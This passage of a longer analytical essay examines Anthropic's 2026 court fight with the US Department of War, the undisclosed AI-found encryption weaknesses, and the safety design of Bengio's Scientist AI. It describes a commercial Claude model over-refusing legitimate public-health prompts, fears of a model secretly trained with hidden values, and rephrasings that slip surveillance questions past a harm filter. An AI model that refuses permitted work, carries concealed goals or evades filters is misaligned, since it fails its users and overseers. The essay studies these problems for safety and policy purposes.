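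Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

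Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported case in which the government had used these powers before, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only contracts with the intelligence agencies. Anthropic told the court that the measures against it would together cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

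### How little the supplier could check

Anthropic's commercial models come with software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and can't block anything. Anthropic can't read the scores or see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

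Suppose an analyst gives Claude Gov the phone records of 50,000 people who attended a protest in Chicago and asks which 200 of them organised it. If Claude answers, the contract hasn't prevented the analyst from getting the names. Anthropic would find out only if an official, a contractor or a reporter told the company. Anthropic could then sue or refuse to supply the next model, but the department would already have the list.

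A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has to ask. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael, on the department's behalf, cited the question as a reason to doubt that the company would keep its software running. The evidence does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

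Anthropic has more influence over the next model than over one it has already delivered, because it can train the new model to respond differently. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. The episode suggests that a model trained to refuse can stop a user when a contract would not, even if the user has good reasons for asking.

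The government's lawyers said they feared that Anthropic would secretly train a model in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy views. The department and outside cloud companies test every new model before they approve it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. The tests might still miss a change that showed up only in rare situations. But the department did not explain in its evidence why testing would be insufficient, and a hidden change is possible with any supplier's model.

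### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other statute. As Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts, that court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

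| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
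| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the department, 2–1 |

Lin found the evidence for the designation slim. It consisted of a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government's lawyers later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, which the memo attributed to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand, and had misapplied the statute. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

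Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber".

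The two courts disagreed most directly about why the department acted. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), argued that the department gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had called for limits on AI since its founding, and that Hegseth moved against it only after it refused the clause. Lin observed that the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk, and that the threats began after the dispute reached the press.

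Timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the department's demand in the same statement. Anthropic probably would not have been excluded without the refusal, since years of advocacy had not led to an exclusion. But a contract dispute does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. That broader ban was part of the case before Lin, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, so its explanation is easier to accept for that measure.

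Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it appears in the statute beside words like "sabotage" and "maliciously". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that she also objected to the majority's definition because it would make a supply chain risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the department thinks unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

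Henderson's reading seems more persuasive, partly because the majority's sets no obvious limit on the Secretary's power. At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is unpredictable in this sense, and every developer shapes its models through training. If those facts are enough to justify exclusion, the Secretary can choose which developer to exclude. The ruling might also encourage suppliers to be less open, because a restriction quietly trained into a model is harder to find and punish than one written into a contract.

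The two rulings are compatible because they rest on different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law for now.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.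 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Many people who like Anthropic's two restrictions would object if a supplier banned using its model to investigate tax evasion by technology companies. But a principle that lets suppliers decide which lawful questions a government may ask would protect that ban as much as Anthropic's restrictions.

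Thayer (2026) develops the practical side of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a military that depends on an AI system faces serious uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over some lawful uses.

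The phrase "mass surveillance" adds to that uncertainty. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether it covers the SAVE checks on voters' citizenship. Someone has to interpret the phrase, and Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable.

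Still, a supplier's refusal is only a veto if the government has nowhere else to go. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Suppose each capable supplier would refuse a particular use with probability one half, independently of the others. If there is only one supplier, the government cannot get its answer half the time. If there are five, the chance that all of them refuse is

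(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

or about 3 per cent. The veto objection would therefore be much stronger against the owner of an oracle far better than any rival's. With several comparable models on sale, the more serious problem is that one supplier's refusal protects very few people.

This is why the terms that other companies accept matter. Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard condition for selling AI to the department. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the announcement that the department would drop Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. He runs a rival company, so he was not a neutral judge. A technical layer could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract did, but only if it could block a request and the customer could not switch it off. Claude Gov's monitor did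 not let Anthropic see or prevent misuse.

### When the law permits the question

A clause allowing "all lawful uses" makes the law the only limit on what a government may ask. That limit could be substantial in a country such as Germany, which strictly restricts the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. US law excludes much less, partly because agencies can buy many records that they would need a warrant to demand.

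Amodei told the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in the surveillance of Americans, and that the law had not been written with this in mind. In a hypothetical case that may illustrate his point, an agency lawfully buys a year of location records for a city of one million adults. A human analyst needs two hours to work out where one person sleeps, works and worships, and whom that person meets. Profiling everyone would take two million hours, or about 1,100 analysts working for a year. If a model can do the same work for 10 cents a person, profiling the whole city costs $100,000. Lawmakers had little reason to prohibit such profiling while no agency could afford the staff.

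Anthropic's second reason for its surveillance limit was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This risk comes mainly from an agent that finds data for itself or a system that misunderstands its instructions. An honest oracle that only answered questions about records it already had would remove most of that risk. The first reason would remain, and might become more important, because a more accurate system would make each profile more useful.

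The government can fairly reply that Congress should fix an outdated law, and that a company has no mandate to fill the gap in the meantime. But a company does not need a mandate to refuse to sell something. The case is difficult when the state punishes the company for refusing, because people the law has failed to protect then also lose whatever protection the company offered.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that people's rights should not depend on a company's choices. It also joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so it does not think this argument justifies letting the government punish suppliers. Anthropic's conduct supports the EFF's argument, since the company gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and could have given up the other two under enough pressure or a different chief executive. The people in the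 records had no say in this and might never have heard about it without the public quarrel.

The limit seems to belong in a statute, which could bind every supplier and the government itself, including an agency that runs a model without any supplier. But with a statute alone, nobody outside the department could see what its analysts were asking, which is the same problem that made Anthropic's contract so weak. Claude Gov's monitor already gives every prompt a risk score. Congress could require the department to keep the prompts and scores, and let a judge or an independent inspector with the right clearance read them.

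## Weaknesses in encryption: a true answer known to a few

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and its rival OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't name any algorithm or describe a method. The companies had already told the US government. Like the navy's submarine detector in the earlier example, a method for breaking encryption is most useful while rivals don't have it.

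### How a fact about numbers can expose a secret

Encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two factors of 3,233 is harder. In the RSA system, a bank publishes a similar number, about 600 digits long, which anyone can use to send it an encrypted message. Someone who knows the number's two factors can read the message. Elliptic curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys, relies on a different calculation that is hard to reverse.

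A mathematical weakness is a quicker way of undoing the calculation. Cryptographers measure security in bits, where breaking a system with b bits of security takes about 2^b steps by the best known method. P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, is supposed to offer 128 bits. Suppose an attacker's computers can do a billion billion steps a second:

| Security | Steps needed | Time to break one key |
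|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 11 trillion years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about two weeks |

An attacker who learned a method that cut the security of P-256 from 128 bits to 80 could start reading messages with the same computers as before. The owner of the key would see nothing unusual, because the attacker works on copies of the messages.

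The attacker could also read old messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and switching to stronger encryption would not protect the copies they have stored. Some of the same systems produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, so breaking them could let an attacker pass off a malicious update as genuine.

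The governor in the strike example needed officers to act on his list, whereas a codebreaker needs computers and intercepted messages, which large intelligence agencies already have.

### Who knew first, and what they told everyone else

The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long officials knew before the public did.

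The first official warning came on 2 December, when the NSA advised the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of systems that use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. In a separate statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to switch. The companies say the new weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying that his company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details.

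Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure someone worried about a bank account more than it reassures a dissident or a foreign ministry.

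The official deadlines for switching are years away. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect the encryption keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the switch. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

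### Guessing at the missing details

Neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries break them completely or only weaken them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the dire speculation that arose without these details, including fears that banks could be vulnerable within days or weeks.

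The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to infer the answer from the NSA's guidance and concluded that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA had told operators to look for several methods it does not approve, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, but had accepted RSA as a stopgap. It did not say that P-256 was weak, though, and the curve's absence from its list of approved methods is not new, because the list dates from 2015. A better clue is that the NSA accepts 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems. By standard estimates this offers about 112 bits of security, so it would be odd to accept it in place of P-256 if P-256 still offered 128. Valsorda's inference seems likely to be right, though Prince told people to assume that RSA was at risk too.

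Even after a correct guess, engineers still have to decide what to replace first. That depends partly on whether the weakness extends to other curves and to more specialised tools built on them, a question int08h (2026) raises in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*.

Outsiders also can't rule out that the NSA had long used such a weakness for surveillance and gave it up only because AI models could now find it, as Wang (2026) suspects in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* Wang has no direct evidence, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. But Whitehouse had heard about it from the Americans and, when asked who made the discovery and why its details were secret, referred the questions to the NSA.

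### The lattice results that outsiders could check

On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a different set of results that its AI had found. They concern lattice cryptography, which uses problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and underlies several of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and also shown them to the US government. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which gives the cryptographers' conclusions, came out on the same day as the results.

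The main result is a method for attacking certain structured lattices with a quantum computer. For a fixed number of components, each of size n, its running time grows like

n^O(log n)

which is far slower growth than that of an exponential such as 2ⁿ. If n is 1,024, for example, 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴, while n raised to the power log₂ n is only 2¹⁰⁰. The O hides a constant in the exponent, however, and that constant can make an attack useless at the sizes people actually use. CIRG estimated, with help from AI models, that attacking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Those standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the favourable growth in n doesn't directly apply to them.

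Because CIRG could read the mathematics, it could tell people that the standards remained safe to adopt, that the attack would probably improve, and that they should choose the highest security level each application could support. It also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on these systems using ordinary computers. None of this is possible for the weaknesses announced on 5 December.

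The contrast doesn't prove that Anthropic should have published those weaknesses too. Publishing the lattice attack posed little risk because nobody can carry it out. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) was similarly safe to publish because the attacks it described, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a shortened version of the cipher AES, didn't affect any system in use. If companies publish harmless discoveries and withhold dangerous ones, outsiders will get most of their practice checking the less important results.

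### Why the Allies hid their success with Enigma

In the Second World War the German armed forces encrypted radio messages with the Enigma machine. The standard army version had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, but it had a flaw in that it never encrypted a letter as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a particular 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the intercepted text and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself. A wrong position had a chance of about (25/26)²⁰, or 46 per cent, of surviving this test, so codebreakers who knew this one fact about the machine could eliminate more than half of the wrong positions before they began searching for the settings.

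Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932, and codebreakers at Bletchley Park later read its messages on a large scale. The Allies let few people see the decrypted messages. Before attacking a supply convoy whose route they had learned this way, they often sent an aircraft over it so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. German naval officers investigated suspicious losses several times and concluded each time that Enigma was secure.

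This advantage was fragile. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could read almost none of their messages for about ten months. The navy had made the change as a general precaution. If it had known that the British were reading its messages, it could have replaced Enigma altogether.

Britain lost little by leaving Enigma's flaws in place, since its own forces used other machines. Today friends and enemies use the same encryption standards, so an agency that hides a weakness to spy on foreigners also leaves its own country's hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it.

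### Publishing the remedy without the method

If the companies published their methods now, anyone with enough computing power could attack systems that have not yet changed their encryption, but as long as the methods stay secret, whoever has them first can read other people's messages. Nobody has produced evidence that the US government is doing this, though outsiders could not tell if it were.

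Software companies face a milder version of this dilemma and usually resolve it through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for a fix (90 days is common), and then publishes. This works well when one company can send out the fix. But a weakness in a mathematical standard affects thousands of products from different makers, and some need new hardware.

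The companies and the NSA told everyone that a weakness exists and what to switch to, but withheld how to exploit it. This compromise is probably better than full disclosure or full secrecy, because people can install post-quantum encryption without understanding why the old kind failed. Valsorda also thinks the attack may be so expensive that few organisations could afford it. If so, only a few rich states could use the published method, while the warning helps everyone who can install an update.

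The compromise depends on how soon others find the same method. Suppose n rival groups are capable of finding it, and each has a probability r of doing so in any month. The chance that the secret survives t months is

(1 − r)^(n × t)

With five groups and r at 1 per cent, the chance that the secret survives is about 74 per cent after six months and 9 per cent after four years. On these invented figures, it would probably still be secret when the companies make their own switch, but not by the British deadline of 2030. If r is 10 per cent, the chance of surviving six months is 4 per cent. Two companies made their discoveries separately within a short period, which suggests that r isn't tiny, though they haven't said whether they found the same weakness. Rivals also learn from an announcement that a weakness exists, and so that the search is worth their money.

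At least a replacement is ready. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already moving to new systems (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Who decides whether the government may keep a flaw

When a US agency learns of a software or hardware flaw that the public doesn't know about, it may want to use the flaw for spying. Officials weigh this against the need to fix the flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which a public charter has described since 2017. A review board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence or police work.

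The board draws its members from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Defenders are represented, since Commerce includes the agency that sets encryption standards and Homeland Security includes the one that defends civilian networks. But the Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat. A member of the National Security Council's staff directs the process, and the council settles disputes. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

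Everyone on the board works for the executive branch. No judge or independent cryptographer takes part. Under a 2019 law, the intelligence committees of Congress receive an annual report, part of which is unclassified. The public part for fiscal year 2023 gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed, 39, but not the number it had kept secret.

It is unclear whether the board considered the 2026 weaknesses. Its rules are better suited to flaws that a manufacturer can patch than to flaws in mathematics that much of the internet uses. The companies also had some control, since they knew the answer and could have published it. The government would not have faced that check if one of its agencies had found the weaknesses itself. But Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows how much the government can do to a company that refuses its terms.

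### What would change if the models were oracles

The companies have not described how their models made the discoveries. The models may not have been oracles, since they may have run programs and planned long searches of their own. But the result was mathematics that people could read, and an oracle could have given them the same power by answering a question. Such an answer would be no less useful to the person who receives it if it came from a system with no goals and no ability to act.

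The oracle's honesty matters less here than it did for the list of strikers, where the governor had to trust its probabilities. Someone with a complete method for breaking encryption can test it privately on a key of their own. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes this point about the attack on HAWK, which anyone could check by running the code to see whether it recovered keys. Checking subtler results, such as a faster but still impractical method, requires formal proofs and human experts. An oracle with a long record of honesty would save its controller some of that work.

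The controllers also decide who else may question the AI. According to a report in The Information that int08h quotes, OpenAI's chief research officer had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". In their joint statement, the two companies justified such research as a way to give defenders time, but said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards should hinder criminals, but they also make it harder for independent cryptographers to find out what the companies and the government already know, unless the cryptographers get some form of wider access. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, which would help without directly giving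 anyone the means to attack.

This case does not show that those who find a dangerous answer will usually give a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on the vulnerable systems themselves, and each may have suspected that other laboratories would soon find the same thing. A government that had a much better oracle than anyone else, and had already replaced its own encryption, would have neither of these reasons to give a warning. Its silence would also be harder to notice than a missing unemployment figure, because nobody would be expecting an announcement.

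## Scientist AI: limiting which questions an oracle will answer

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic discoveries, they said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with attacks. An oracle's designers could go further and have it refuse whole classes of question. Scientist AI, a design by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, includes this kind of restriction. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The design is mainly meant to stop an AI from acquiring goals of its own, and its rules about what people may ask are much less detailed.

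### Three pillars of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs has no such preference, but it acquires one if its makers arbitrarily give cats double weight.
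- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and draw inferences.

They argue that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only output probabilities. The designers restrict two pillars in case one restriction fails.

This protects people less well from a controller. In the strike example, the governor already has the goal of stopping the strike, and the police give him plenty of affordances. He lacks only the intelligence to find the organisers. Once the oracle supplies it, the governor and the oracle together have all three pillars.

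### Training data that record who said what

AI systems learn mostly from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and some of it is false. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a remedy called contextualisation. Software would rewrite "Newton has an apple" as "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". The new sentence can be true even if Newton had no apple, and the system has to infer from other evidence whether he did. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, whereas Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who make such claims.

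In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, the results of computations, and proofs. They label nearly everything else with its source, venue and date. Such a system could have helped Soviet planners by recording only that Ryazan reported 150,000 tons of meat, and then estimating how much meat there was.

### How the system produces an answer

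A component called the estimator takes a statement and some background information, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Another component, the generator, proposes explanations for the estimator to check. Suppose an engineer asks how likely a bridge is to fail this winter, and the generator suggests that its cables may have corroded. The estimator gives corrosion a probability of 0.2. It puts the chance of failure at 0.3 with corrosion and 0.01 without, so the answer is

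0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068

or about 7 per cent, and the engineer can inspect the reasoning. The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator can give a misleading argument a low probability. But the estimator does have to be neutral. It might also hold beliefs that it can't express in words, a problem the 2026 paper says it has only partly solved.

To keep the estimator neutral, its designers would train it on fixed data and ignore what happened after people read its answers, a rule they call consequence invariance. The rule even forbids choosing between two versions of the system according to how they performed after release. The 2026 paper then derives a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator:

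P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If untrained, randomly initialised estimators were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. R should be tiny because a dangerous estimator must make many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, seriously harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If one estimator in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. The theorem doesn't assume independence, so this number is only an illustration.

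The argument covers harm from wrong answers. The governor's list of strikers requires no errors, so a small C × R does nothing to prevent it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Publishing a forecast can change the event it predicts, as with the company profits in Armstrong and O'Rorke's example. Researchers call this performative prediction. An estimator that ignores this effect will make mistakes, but one that accounts for it might learn to choose answers that help bring about what they predict.

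Scientist AI's designers try to avoid both problems with counterfactual questions, which ask about an imagined situation. One version, from the 2025 paper, tells the system to assume that its answer will be deleted at once. The LawZero overview instead has trainers ask what the probability of an event would be if the system gave the answer q, for many values of q. The estimator only reports what would follow from each answer, and separate code chooses which one to publish. A forecast is consistent if

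q = P(event, if the system publishes q)

Suppose dockers will strike only if they expect others to join them. If the published chance of a strike is below 50 per cent, the real chance is 10 per cent, and otherwise it is 90 per cent. A forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent would then be accurate if published. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between forecasts without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the least definite one, but these two are equally definite. The 2026 paper also lets the code choose the forecast with the lower risk of whatever event the designers have defined as harmful. If a government has defined a dock strike as harmful, the system will publish 10 per cent, the dockers will probably stay at work, and the forecast will be accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* would have the system publish both numbers, which would at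 least let the dockers see that the outcome depended on them.

In other cases no forecast is consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a jam is 50 per cent or more, which cuts the real chance to 10 per cent, and crowd onto it when the published chance is lower, which raises the real chance to 90 per cent. Under the 2026 paper's method, the oracle would publish the forecast with roughly the smallest error, which here is 50 per cent, 40 points too high. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to counterfactual questions is still an open problem.

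### What the public could ask

In 2025 Bengio and his fellow designers warned that someone could misuse a neutral system to design biological weapons, tailor propaganda to influence an election, or model voters' behaviour to find the best ways of "suppressing opposition". They stressed that dealing with these risks requires laws and treaties as well as technical measures. In April 2026 Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that extreme concentration of power was probably even more likely than loss of control, because he now saw a way to prevent AI from escaping control by accident.

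Fornasiere and colleagues therefore write that access to Scientist AI "will need to be restricted and regulated". They are still optimistic that LawZero can build a safe interface for the public, with these limits:

1. A **facts-only rule** would make users phrase every question in the plain form that the training data reserve for known facts. They couldn't ask the system to produce what some person would say.
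2. A **behaviour rule** would forbid questions about how agents behave. The overview's example of a forbidden question asks what an expert chemist would do, in the user's position, to make LSD.
3. A **harm filter**, which is a second copy of Scientist AI, would estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm and block it if the risk was too high.

The overview spends only a few sentences on these limits, so applying them to hard cases takes some guesswork. The behaviour rule is particularly unclear. It could forbid only questions about what some agent would do to reach a goal, because users could follow the answer as a plan. It could also be read more broadly, as forbidding any question about what people do. A doctor then couldn't ask how many patients will finish a course of tablets, and the system would be of little use in medicine or economics.

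### Five sample questions

Answers to the five questions below would help someone who wanted power over others. The facts-only rule stops none of the questions, because a user can phrase each as a statement that is either true or false ("Anna Berg will join Saturday's protest").

| Question | Behaviour rule | Wording that might avoid the rule | What the harm filter has to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
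| Where does this woman probably live? | Allows it | None needed | Delivering a summons, or stalking her |
| Who wrote this anonymous post? | Blocks it only on the broad reading | "Whose published writing is most like this?" | Tracing a blackmailer, or punishing a critic |
| Who will join Saturday's protest? | Blocks it on the broad reading | "Which phones will be in the main square at noon on Saturday?" | Planning first aid, or making arrests |
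| Which officials would obey an unlawful order? | Blocks it on the broad reading | "Which officials have never refused an order?" | Preventing a coup, or organising one |
| Does this cipher have a flaw? | Allows it | None needed | Repairing it, or reading other people's messages |

Contextualisation could make the system especially good at identifying who wrote an anonymous post. The training data keep the name of whoever made each claim, along with the place and date, so that the system can judge how far to trust it. The data therefore include labelled samples of many people's writing. A manager at the chemical plant in the earlier example could ask the system to compare the anonymous letter with everything the plant's 400 workers had posted online.

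Questions about protesters and obedient officials are about behaviour, so even a crude version of the broad rule would catch them in their original wording. To catch the version about phones, a filter must be able to infer why someone would ask it. Scientist AI might do this better than ChatGPT, which sometimes fell for tricks in Hussain's tests. The question about officials may matter most for power concentration, because an official's refusal can be the last obstacle to an unlawful order. A list of officials who have never refused such an order would be a rough substitute for the forbidden answer.

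The question about a cipher is pure mathematics, so only the harm filter could stop it, and it isn't obvious that the filter should. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and says that cases where refusing is risky need separate analysis. Refusing to tell a bank about a flaw leaves its customers exposed to anyone else who finds it.

### Small harms that add up, and refusals that reveal the answer

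The harm filter therefore has to do most of the work. In the 2026 paper, it compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it refuses, and blocks the answer if

log odds(harm | answer) − log odds(harm | refusal) ≥ α

where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and α is the threshold.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the governor crushes a trade union, and the filter blocks any answer that would raise the odds of this harm by 10 per cent or more. Each organiser's address raises them by only 2 per cent, so the filter releases it. After 200 addresses, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, and the chance has risen to about 35 per cent.

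The paper notes that individually acceptable answers can add up to a large harm. It suggests a total risk budget for a series of answers, but leaves the details to future work. The estimator has no memory of earlier questions, so the surrounding code would have to keep a log and pass it to the filter. A user who requests 200 addresses through 200 accounts might still appear in the log as 200 people asking for one address each.

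Refusals can also reveal the answer being withheld. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie." Suppose the plant's manager asks about each of the 400 workers in turn, "Did this person write the letter?" The filter releases the answers for 399 of them, because a probability close to zero does no harm, but it refuses to release the answer of 95 per cent for the writer. The only refusal identifies her, much as silence revealed the worst unemployment figure in Milgrom's argument.

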